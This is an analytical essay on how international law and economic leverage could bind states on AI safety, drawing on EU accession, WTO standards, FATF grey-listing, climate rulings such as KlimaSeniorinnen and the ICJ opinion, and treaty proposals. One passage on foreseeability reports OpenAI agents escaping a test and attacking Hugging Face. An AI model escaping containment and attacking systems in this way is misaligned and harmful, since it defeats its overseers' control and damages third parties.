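Suppose *V* is 20, *C* is 6, *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.1. The gain from complying, (*q* − *r*)*V*, is then 14, which exceeds *C*, so the government goes ahead. If it suspects that the members will keep it out anyway, *q* might fall to 0.3. The gain is then only 4, which is less than *C*, so it stops reforming. Turkey has reason to suspect this. *International Organizations*, an article on how authoritarian governments use these bodies, notes that the EU has offered membership selectively, partly on grounds of identity.

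Some governments refuse even a credible offer because complying would threaten their hold on power. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to start membership talks, citing the undemocratic conduct of Vladimír Mečiar's government. Mečiar did not change course, and Slovakia caught up only after he lost power in the 1998 election.

Once a country has joined, *r* is close to 1, because the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. Hungary joined in 2004, and from 2010 Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and the independent media. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend a state's voting rights, but only after they unanimously find a serious and persistent breach. For years Poland's government promised to protect Hungary. *International Organizations* describes Hungary as using the EU's slowness to its advantage. The European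 Parliament started the procedure in 2018, and ministers were preparing to discuss its resolution in September 2019.

The EU recovered some leverage by attaching conditions to money. A regulation in force since 2021 lets the Council suspend payments by qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary, and the Commission withheld larger sums under other rules. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority and gave its judges' council more power. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10.2 billion, one day before a summit at which the EU needed Hungary not to veto talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost the first €1 billion of the suspended money because it missed a deadline.

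The money led to real but partial reforms, and Hungary could trade its veto on other subjects for some of the money. An AI body that relied on entry conditions would have the same problem, so it would need a benefit it could still withhold after a state joined.

### How trade law gives voluntary standards legal weight

WTO membership gives a country access to other members' markets, and WTO rules already attach a condition to safety regulation. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government setting compulsory product rules must use the relevant international standard as a basis for them, if one exists, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard for purposes such as safety is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

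A dispute about tinned fish shows how much this can matter. An EU regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly around Europe. Peru exported a related Pacific species. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, had a voluntary standard under which such fish could be sold as sardines if the label added a country, region or species. Peru complained to the WTO and won before a panel. In September 2002 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, largely agreed:

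- The Codex standard counted even if Codex members had not adopted it by consensus.
- A regulation that contradicts a standard does not use it "as a basis".
- The complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate, and Peru had done so.

The EU changed its labelling rules in 2003 because of a Codex standard that it had never accepted as law. Codex standards are not binding, but the EU had accepted a trade agreement that made this one a benchmark. By accepting the agreement, the EU had consented in general to benchmarks that other bodies would write.

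For AI, the likely benchmarks come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Sekine lists several of their joint AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on handling its risks. ISO can adopt a standard with two-thirds of the participating members' votes if no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A country could therefore have to defend a law that departs from an AI standard its own standards body voted against.

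Suppose ISO adopted a test of whether an AI-controlled laboratory machine could help produce a pathogen, and Brazil insisted on a stricter test of its own. An exporting country could complain, and Brazil would lose if the complainant showed that the ISO test achieved Brazil's aim. The standard would then limit how strict national rules could be. It would not set a minimum for every country, because Article 2.4 applies only to governments that choose to regulate, so a country with no law on frontier AI models could ignore every ISO standard without breaking a trade rule.

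It is also unclear which agreement applies. The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, and developers mostly sell online access to frontier models, which looks more like a service. Sekine thinks AI can be either, but concentrates on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) because the EU has favoured applying GATS rules to digital services. GATS refers to international standards in weaker terms than the agreement on technical barriers does. Sekine finds that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as "technical standards" under GATS, and that the EU could probably defend them under exceptions for safety or public morals. The EU would have to show that the requirements were necessary, given how much they contribute to their aim and how far they restrict trade. A complainant could argue that an existing ISO standard was a less restrictive alternative.

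Enforcement has become much weaker since the *Sardines* case. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can therefore prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not. A trade dispute over AI standards between the EU and China could still end in a binding decision, but the United States could block a decision against itself.

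### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the money-laundering body mentioned earlier, manages without a treaty or a tribunal. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply its recommendations to some 200 countries and territories. FATF (2025) describes the procedure for putting a country on its "grey list" and taking it off again:

1. Assessors carry out a mutual evaluation, in which they examine the country's laws and how well they work. They identify strategic deficiencies.
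2. The country normally has a one-year observation period in which to fix them, with help from FATF and the regional bodies.
3. If it makes too little progress, a regional review group drafts an action plan in consultation with the country.
4. The country's government makes a high-level political commitment to the plan. FATF then lists the country as being under increased monitoring.
5. When the country has completed the plan, the review group visits to check that the reforms will last.
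6. FATF removes the country from the list, and its regional body goes on monitoring it.

The fourth step makes the procedure look consensual, but a government that refuses to cooperate risks being blacklisted. FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the blacklist after FATF's October 2026 meeting.

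Grey-listing carries no such formal penalty. National Law Review points out that FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, and that an American bank's legal duties come from American law. Any harm comes from banks and investors that decide that doing business there is no longer worth the risk or the paperwork.

Pakistan, which is not a FATF member, went onto the organisation's grey list in June 2018 at the request of the United States. No treaty required Pakistan to carry out the FATF's action plan, but it worked through 34 action items, passed a series of laws and prosecuted people who financed terrorism. It came off the list in October 2022.

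### How much a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold made the best-known estimate in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a paper for the IMF. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They had to separate the effect of a listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates, investors' appetite for risk, and a country's growth and credit rating. Including every such variable makes estimates imprecise, and choosing a few by hand invites bias, so they used lasso, a statistical method that keeps the variables that help predict the outcome and drops the rest.

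"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows: An Analysis Using Machine Learning" found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force grey-listed a country. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6 per cent. Because the study compares flows with quarterly GDP, a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter would receive about $760 million less. A simpler analysis in the same paper shows inflows falling sharply at the time of listing and then recovering, with money leaving a few quarters earlier, perhaps because domestic investors expected the listing.

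Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the effect concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) re-examines a 2019 study by Julia Morse that found a 15 to 16 per cent fall in bank inflows. Morse's sample contained only 10 listed countries. The effect disappeared when Case-Ruchala and Nance added the other countries listed in those years, and they found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment either.

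The newer estimates make a loss of a few per cent of quarterly GDP more believable than 7.6 per cent, at least for poorer countries that depend on foreign banks. But governments decide how to respond before anyone has measured the damage, so fear of being listed may influence them more than the actual cost. Lagarda and Verastegui also find that a country recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after it leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to restore relationships they have ended. A government therefore has more to gain by avoiding a listing than by reforming afterwards.

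None of this shows that FATF's lists reduce money laundering. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries had a low effectiveness rating. A country can pass the laws its action plan requires long before it has the staff to apply them. An AI safety list that judged countries by their legislation would have the same weakness.

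### Which countries escape the lists

Critics have long complained that rich countries wrote rules that burden poor ones. Al-Jarani (2017), in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford to) Win*, argues that high-income countries used FATF to impose a failing approach on the rest of the world. FATF members can be listed too, as Turkey and South Africa were when they were grey-listed. But no G7 country has ever been on the grey list or the blacklist. In its 2016 evaluation, FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for the rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not granted Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia.

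FATF changed its selection rules partly in response. It now gives priority for review to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda, told AML Intelligence that members who meet the criteria would "automatically enter the process" and have less time to improve than poorer countries.

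FATF's new evaluation of the United States will test that promise. FATF adopted it in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, The Tribune reports. In March 2025 the Treasury had exempted American companies from the ownership register that Congress created after the last evaluation. A columnist at Coda Story argues that FATF will lose its credibility if it spares the Trump administration, and may lose the United States as a member if it does not. FATF decides by consensus, so a member has a better chance than an outsider of resisting its own listing.

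### Informal power beside consensual law

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined whether international law was abandoning consent, as Helfer and Guzman had suggested. He looked at competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, areas where a global problem gives states a reason to override objectors. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states and institutions were increasingly bypassing it through informal bodies and unilateral measures. Consent matters less in these, and there is often a clear hierarchy between the powerful and the rest.

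In competition law, states have unilaterally applied their own rules to foreign companies. Since a 1945 case about an aluminium cartel, American courts have applied American law to agreements that companies make abroad if the agreements are intended to affect the American market and do affect it. Efforts to negotiate worldwide competition rules failed, but foreign companies still became subject to American and later European rules. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs observe in their *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* that Krisch mainly describes this trend and does not rigorously explain it. The three fields he examines are also too few to establish how common the trend is.

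The minimum tax on multinational companies is a newer case that fits his description well. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, designed it with the G20. The rules are not a treaty, but Coutinho (2026) finds in *Institutional Authority Without Ratification* that they have binding effects in practice, because countries that stay out risk losing tax revenue. If a company's home country taxes it at less than 15 per cent, other countries may collect the difference. Any country may join the talks, but she argues that the way they work and their technical complexity favour rich states.

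In 2025 the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the global minimum tax to American companies. That June, the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the minimum tax, and the wider group of participating countries accepted an exemption in January 2026. A smaller country with the same objections would have had little leverage to win an exemption.

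### What could play the part of market access for AI

An AI safety condition needs something that developers or their governments cannot easily do without. The main candidates are the following.

| What could be withheld | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan, with American power over those that use American technology | Takes years to have an effect, since existing chips keep working |
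| Advanced AI chips | American designers such as Nvidia, factories in Taiwan, and American export rules | Smuggling, and Chinese substitutes |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Alibaba and Huawei strong in China | Does not affect a developer that owns its data centres |
| Customers | The United States, China, the EU and other large markets | Does not affect models that developers use only internally |

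Access to chips is the most promising form of leverage because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It has also used access to chips as a reward. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave up Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

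The licence conditions guard against the chips being diverted to China. They do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, but the licence could also require this. Some proposals for an international AI body go further and would reserve chips for countries the body has certified.

Cloud providers could act faster than chip suppliers, since they can cut off a customer within minutes and can usually see how much computing power the customer uses. A condition on cloud computing would mostly affect start-ups and countries without large data centres of their own. Denying access to customers works best against a developer that depends on foreign sales, and the EU already makes access to its market conditional on following the AI Act.

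All of these forms of pressure weaken with use, because a government that expects to lose access has a reason to build its own supply. China has spent heavily on doing so since 2022. In 2025 its regulators even discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

### Why conditions bind others more easily than those who set them

Powerful states can retaliate against conditions on market access. From 2012 the EU required airlines flying to or from Europe to surrender allowances for their carbon emissions, including emissions outside European airspace. The European Court of Justice had upheld the scheme, but the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply, China barred its airlines from taking part, and Airbus said that China was holding up orders for its aircraft. In November 2012 the EU suspended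 the scheme for flights to and from other continents. Both countries valued access to Europe, but each could impose a comparable loss in return.

China showed that it could also push back against restrictions on chips. After it limited exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic components, the United States agreed in late 2025 to pause some of its newest export restrictions. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that controls access can give up a safety condition in exchange for something it wants more.

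American developers have American chips and cloud computing whether or not their government adopts international safety rules. In the inequality about EU candidates, *q* therefore equals *r*, and complying earns them no extra access. Only pressure from other countries could change that. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory they need. Together they could in theory supply the United States only if it adopted safety rules. But they depend on American military support, and their factories depend on American software and equipment, so the American government could respond with a larger threat.

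The United States has more leverage over China, but would struggle to use it for safety alone. If it made chip sales depend on tests that its own developers did not have to pass, the Chinese government would reasonably treat the tests as one more trade restriction. Requiring US developers to pass the same tests would make the offer more credible, but no outside body has the leverage to make the United States do so.

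## Climate rulings that found new duties in existing law

The United States and China would find it harder to escape a duty that already binds them than to refuse a treaty, veto a Security Council resolution or withstand most economic pressure. In 2024 and 2025 international courts held that rules governments had accepted for other purposes require states to limit greenhouse gas emissions, including those of private companies. A few lawyers now argue that similar rules already oblige states to control the risks of AI.

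### KlimaSeniorinnen and the right to private life

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for its members and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Swiss environment department rejected the women's request in April 2017, and two Swiss courts dismissed their case. The association and four individual women then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the 46-member Council of Europe, not the EU.

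The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and does not mention the environment. But Article 8 protects private and family life, and judges had applied it to pollution since the 1990s. In *López Ostra v Spain* (1994) they held that Spain had failed to protect a family from the fumes of a privately owned waste plant near their home. In April 2024 the Court extended this reasoning from one plant to the whole climate:

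1. Article 8 includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health and well-being.
2. A state must therefore adopt and apply rules capable of limiting those effects, which in practice means regulating whoever produces the emissions.
3. States have wide discretion over the means, but less over whether to set adequate goals.
4. They need a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, interim targets, and a carbon budget (a total for what the country may still emit) or something equivalent.

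International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* explains that Switzerland had no such budget and had missed earlier targets. The judges found a breach of Article 8 by 16 votes to one, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024). They also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association proper access to justice. The dissenter, the British judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had created a new right that the Convention did not contain. His description of the judgment is close to what Helfer means by an expansive ruling.

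The Court also set limits. It let the association sue but rejected the four women's individual complaints because climate change did not affect them severely enough to make them victims. On the same day it dismissed two other climate cases, both listed in the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*. In one, young people in Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others. The Court refused to hold the other countries responsible under the Convention for how their emissions affected people in Portugal. The same reasoning would be a serious obstacle for AI cases, where the people harmed may live far from the developer.

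### How Switzerland responded

The Court ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs but left the choice of climate measures to Switzerland and the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance with the Court's judgments.

In declarations passed in June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the Court of judicial activism and said they saw no reason for Switzerland to do more. The government's response in August was milder. It criticised the Court's broad reading of the Convention but said Switzerland already met the judgment's climate requirements, partly because of a law parliament had passed in March 2024. It continued reporting to the Committee of Ministers, which kept the case open in March 2025 and asked for more information about how Switzerland had set its emission limits.

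Baehr (2025), the association's lead counsel, argues that the judgment requires Switzerland to set a fair national carbon budget compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and pass laws to keep emissions within it. The government thinks its existing targets are enough. The Committee of Ministers cannot fine Switzerland the way the European Court of Justice could fine an EU member, so a government that says it has complied can delay further action for a long time.

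### How the climate question reached the International Court of Justice

An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding statement of what the law is, given at the request of an international body. The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for one on any legal question. It had done so only 19 times before the climate request, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog. A single state can neither ask for an opinion nor veto the Assembly's request. In 2003 the Assembly asked about the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, even though the United States voted against the request.

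Law students in the Pacific started the climate campaign in 2019, and Vanuatu's government took it up. Vanuatu's draft resolution asked what obligations states have to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023. By then, 132 states had co-sponsored it, according to Power Law Africa's *UN* (2023).

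In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in an opinion requested by a group of small island states, that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution under the 1982 law-of-the-sea convention. The convention defines pollution as any substance or energy that people introduce into the sea with harmful effects, which includes carbon dioxide even though the negotiators were mostly thinking of oil and waste. The ICJ relied repeatedly on this opinion in its own climate opinion of 23 July 2025.

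### The duty to prevent harm and the standard of due diligence

The most important rule for AI is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other countries. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) traces it to two old cases. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged land in the United States. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

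Some governments told the Court that this duty covered only direct harm across a border and did not fit a problem to which every country contributes. The United States and China were among those arguing that the climate treaties should be the main source of states' obligations. The Court held that the treaties do not displace the customary duty, which also binds states that have not joined them. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States did in January 2026, therefore still has the duty. Customary law can reduce the participation deficit in this way without any state ratifying a treaty.

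The duty does not require a state to succeed in preventing harm. It requires due diligence, which means using all the means reasonably available. The Court named several elements:

- laws and procedures that regulate public and private operators, with monitoring and enforcement
- an active search for scientific information about the risk
- attention to current international standards, including non-binding ones
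- precaution where the science is uncertain
- an assessment of risky activities in advance, and in some cases notice to other states

States with more money and expertise must do more. For climate change the Court called the standard "stringent".

Governments had also objected that they do not control what private companies emit. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a company, so the Court did not need to treat the company's emissions as acts of the state. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend itself simply by pointing out that a private developer had built a dangerous AI model.

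### What an advisory opinion changes

The ICJ's climate opinion is not binding, but the duties it describes bind states if the Court has described them correctly. A government that rejects the opinion has to explain why 15 judges misread the law. This is harder than usual because the opinion was unanimous, which had happened only four times before in the Court's history, according to the American Society of International Law.

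Earlier opinions have had mixed results. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain refused at first, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius. Israel kept building its wall after the Court called it unlawful in 2004.

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly backed the climate opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The resolution asks states to keep their Paris pledges and take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate, according to dpa-AFX's *UN General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). The American representative objected that the resolution made inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels, the Bulgarian newspaper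 24 Chasa reports.

National courts may matter more than the Assembly. In January 2026 a court in The Hague, relying on the European Convention, held that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that further lawsuits will draw on the Assembly's resolution. But Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, found that concrete policy advances were limited nine months after the opinion. So far the opinion has given campaigners better arguments in court but has not visibly changed what large emitters do.

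### Who has made a similar argument about AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives the fullest argument that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them.

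*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which is mainly about whether AI systems could have rights, reaches a similar conclusion in passing. It argues that a state can be responsible for failing to protect civilians from being killed by non-state actors, which would probably include AI.

The ICJ's opinion, which came after Druzin and his co-authors wrote, only partly supports their argument. The Court accepted that a state breaches its duty if it disregards plausible signs of a risk. But it treated precaution as a guide to how much diligence a state owes under the duty to prevent harm, not as a separate obligation to regulate. An AI case would therefore be stronger if it began with the duty to prevent harm and used precaution to support it.

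That argument would run as follows. Developers in a state's territory create a foreseeable risk of significant harm in other countries. The state knows of the risk, or would know if it looked, from scientific panels and incident reports. It can regulate the developers but has not taken reasonable steps to do so, and has therefore breached its duty of due diligence. No government appears to have proposed asking the ICJ for an opinion on this or bringing a case.

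### Whether an environmental duty extends to AI

In its 2025 opinion, the Court discussed only the environment. The 1949 case, which had nothing to do with pollution, is the best evidence that the duty is wider. It also answers an objection specific to AI, that a model often does harm only because somebody misuses it. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

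In 2001, the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. They cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, if it results from the physical consequences of an activity. Harm from a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model's help would fit this fairly well. So might harm from an AI-run attack that shut down a foreign hospital's power supply, but data theft or election interference would fit badly.

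States have so far not accepted such an extension for cyber operations, which are the closest test. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen writes that there is no consensus on how due diligence applies to cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading study of the law on cyber operations, recognises only a limited duty that applies when a state knows, or should have known, of a serious harm. It does not require the state to monitor its networks or prevent attacks in advance. Jensen concludes that the climate opinion changes nothing for now, but he worries that others will use its reasoning to demand much more of governments.

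*Climate Advisory Opinions and the Emergence of General Principles* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues, based on advisory opinions from the ICJ and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, that prevention and due diligence are becoming general principles of law, and welcomes this development.

The duty to prevent harm could plausibly extend to AI where the harm is physical and severe. The case is much weaker for ordinary cyber incidents, because governments have had years to accept a duty to prevent them and have mostly avoided doing so. Many governments also run their own cyber operations, which gives them a reason to keep the duty narrow.

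### Whether the risk is well enough established

The ICJ could be strict about climate change because it considered the risk "indisputably established". Governments had spent decades approving reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and the judges relied heavily on those reports. Druzin and his co-authors concede that scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction and how likely that is.

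In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, the counterpart of the climate panel, by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Opposing the panel would not in itself excuse the United States from knowing what it finds, since the ICJ expects capable states to look for scientific information themselves.

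Uncertainty matters less if the possible harm is large. The ICJ considers probability and severity together, and the 2001 articles expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. Suppose a factory has a 50 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage abroad, an expected loss of $50 million. If an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 20 times as much. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $10 million. The Court does not prescribe this calculation, but a government defending itself would certainly point out that nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell these two AI cases apart.

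The argument is stronger for narrower risks. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no government with a frontier developer could credibly say that such an escape was unforeseeable. One incident is enough to show a need to examine how developers contain their agents, though it does not establish a risk of catastrophe. A court could reasonably start with containment and leave extinction aside.

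Even a strong scientific panel could not settle whether a state had met its legal duties. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ climate-related obligations* notes that Judge Georg Nolte, in a declaration attached to the climate opinion, stressed that science cannot determine how far a state has acted wrongfully. An AI panel could report that a model helps novices make a pathogen, but judges would have to decide whether the government had done enough about it.

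### Whether governments have failed to regulate developers

The United States and China have more expertise and more control over frontier developers than any other state, so due diligence requires more of them. But both countries already have some AI rules. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, though these focus heavily on political content, and California has its own law on frontier AI. To find a breach, a court would have to decide that such measures fall short of what a reasonable government would do, and governments have not agreed on what that is.

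Voluntary standards could help to fill this gap, because the ICJ treats non-binding norms as relevant to what due diligence requires. If most leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities under the EU's code of practice, a government that lets a developer skip such tests will find it harder to show due diligence. But a government that relied entirely on voluntary promises would struggle to meet the Court's requirement that states monitor and enforce.

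A claim brought before any AI disaster had happened would face a further difficulty. The ICJ said in 2025 that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes damage. But the accused state would rely on the court's 2007 judgment about the Bosnian war, which held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The duty to assess risks in advance avoids this problem better, since a state can breach it by skipping the assessment. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly about pulp mills on their shared river. Argentina won this finding without proving that the mill in operation caused pollution, but the mill stayed open.

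### Which court could hear a case

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for the dispute in question. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. The Court ruled against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The People's Republic of China has never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. Neither government has joined an AI treaty that would give the Court jurisdiction.

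Other countries are easier to sue. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction with some reservations, and so do Japan and the Netherlands. But the state bringing the case would probably have to show that it had suffered harm itself. For climate change, the Court let any state complain of a breach, because all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Judges would have to accept that AI threatens a similar common interest before they let any state bring an AI case.

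Human rights courts are even less useful against the United States and China, the two main AI powers. Neither is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the right to life, but it does not let individuals complain to the treaty's monitoring committee and maintains that the treaty does not apply outside American territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Britain is the most likely target for a case modelled on *KlimaSeniorinnen*. An association could argue that Britain had left the safety of frontier AI models largely to voluntary testing, but it would have to lose in the British courts before going to the European Court of Human Rights.

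An advisory opinion avoids the problem of jurisdiction, because requesting one takes only a majority in the General Assembly. The Assembly could ask, for example, what obligations states have to prevent serious harm abroad from AI models that companies develop in their territory. A neutrally worded question might pass, judging by the vote on the scientific panel, but the divided vote on Russia's AI draft suggests that a question aimed at Western companies would split the Assembly.

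### Standards of conduct and technical limits

Even a favourable opinion would not contain a compute threshold or a list of tests. The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* required Switzerland to quantify its emission limits but did not supply the number. They could be that specific because governments had already agreed on the Paris temperature goals and scientists had worked out what those goals meant for emissions. No treaty sets a maximum acceptable risk from AI, so a court would have little basis for going beyond general requirements to test models, monitor developers and report serious incidents.

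The ICJ might also avoid the hardest question. In 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In 1996 the judges split seven to seven, and the Court held by the president's casting vote that it could not decide whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons more than carbon dioxide in that the strongest military powers regard it as important to their security. An evasive opinion could leave supporters of binding rules worse off than before they asked, because governments would cite it as evidence that the law does not restrict them.

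## Proposals for an international AI body and how they treat states that disagree

No treaty contains a compute threshold for judges to apply, so many people who want binding limits on frontier AI models propose a new treaty and a new international body to run it. Each proposal has to specify who makes later rules, by what vote, whether outvoted members can opt out, and what happens to states that never join. Governments argued about similar questions over atomic energy in 1946.

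### The Baruch Plan and the veto

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

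Baruch took most of this from a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but he added swift punishment for violators. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment, though they would keep their veto on other subjects.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed first banning the weapons and destroying existing ones, and he defended the veto. The Soviet Union had a serious objection to the order of the American steps, because it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. It also expected to lose most UN votes, because the United States could usually count on a majority. The Commission endorsed the main American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed them in the Security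 Council in June 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have rejected any version of the plan. But removing the veto required the agreement of a state that expected to need it. An AI treaty that removed American and Chinese vetoes would face the same difficulty. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, they left nuclear programmes under national control, and the agency inspects mainly under agreements with individual states.

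### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a system closer to aviation audits and the Financial Action Task Force's lists than to Baruch's authority. Governments would still regulate their own developers, but an International AI Organisation would set minimum standards for that regulation and certify each jurisdiction that met them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Certification could also depend on applying these trade rules, so a member that broke them might lose its own certificate.

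Under this scheme, a state that dislikes a standard can ignore it, but would lose access to members' markets. Like other limits on chip sales, this would put less pressure on the United States than on most countries. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, since a car part designed with an uncertified AI model looks the same as any other. The proposal leaves out military AI, which makes it easier to negotiate but exempts some of the systems that other governments fear most.

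### Treaties that could stop a training run

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the developers' security and internal governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would therefore depend on the auditors' findings and would not need a new agreement between governments. But governments choose the institutes' staff and can rewrite their mandates, as the United States did in 2025 when it renamed its institute and narrowed its role. A pause that the American institute opposed would be hard to enforce against an American company.

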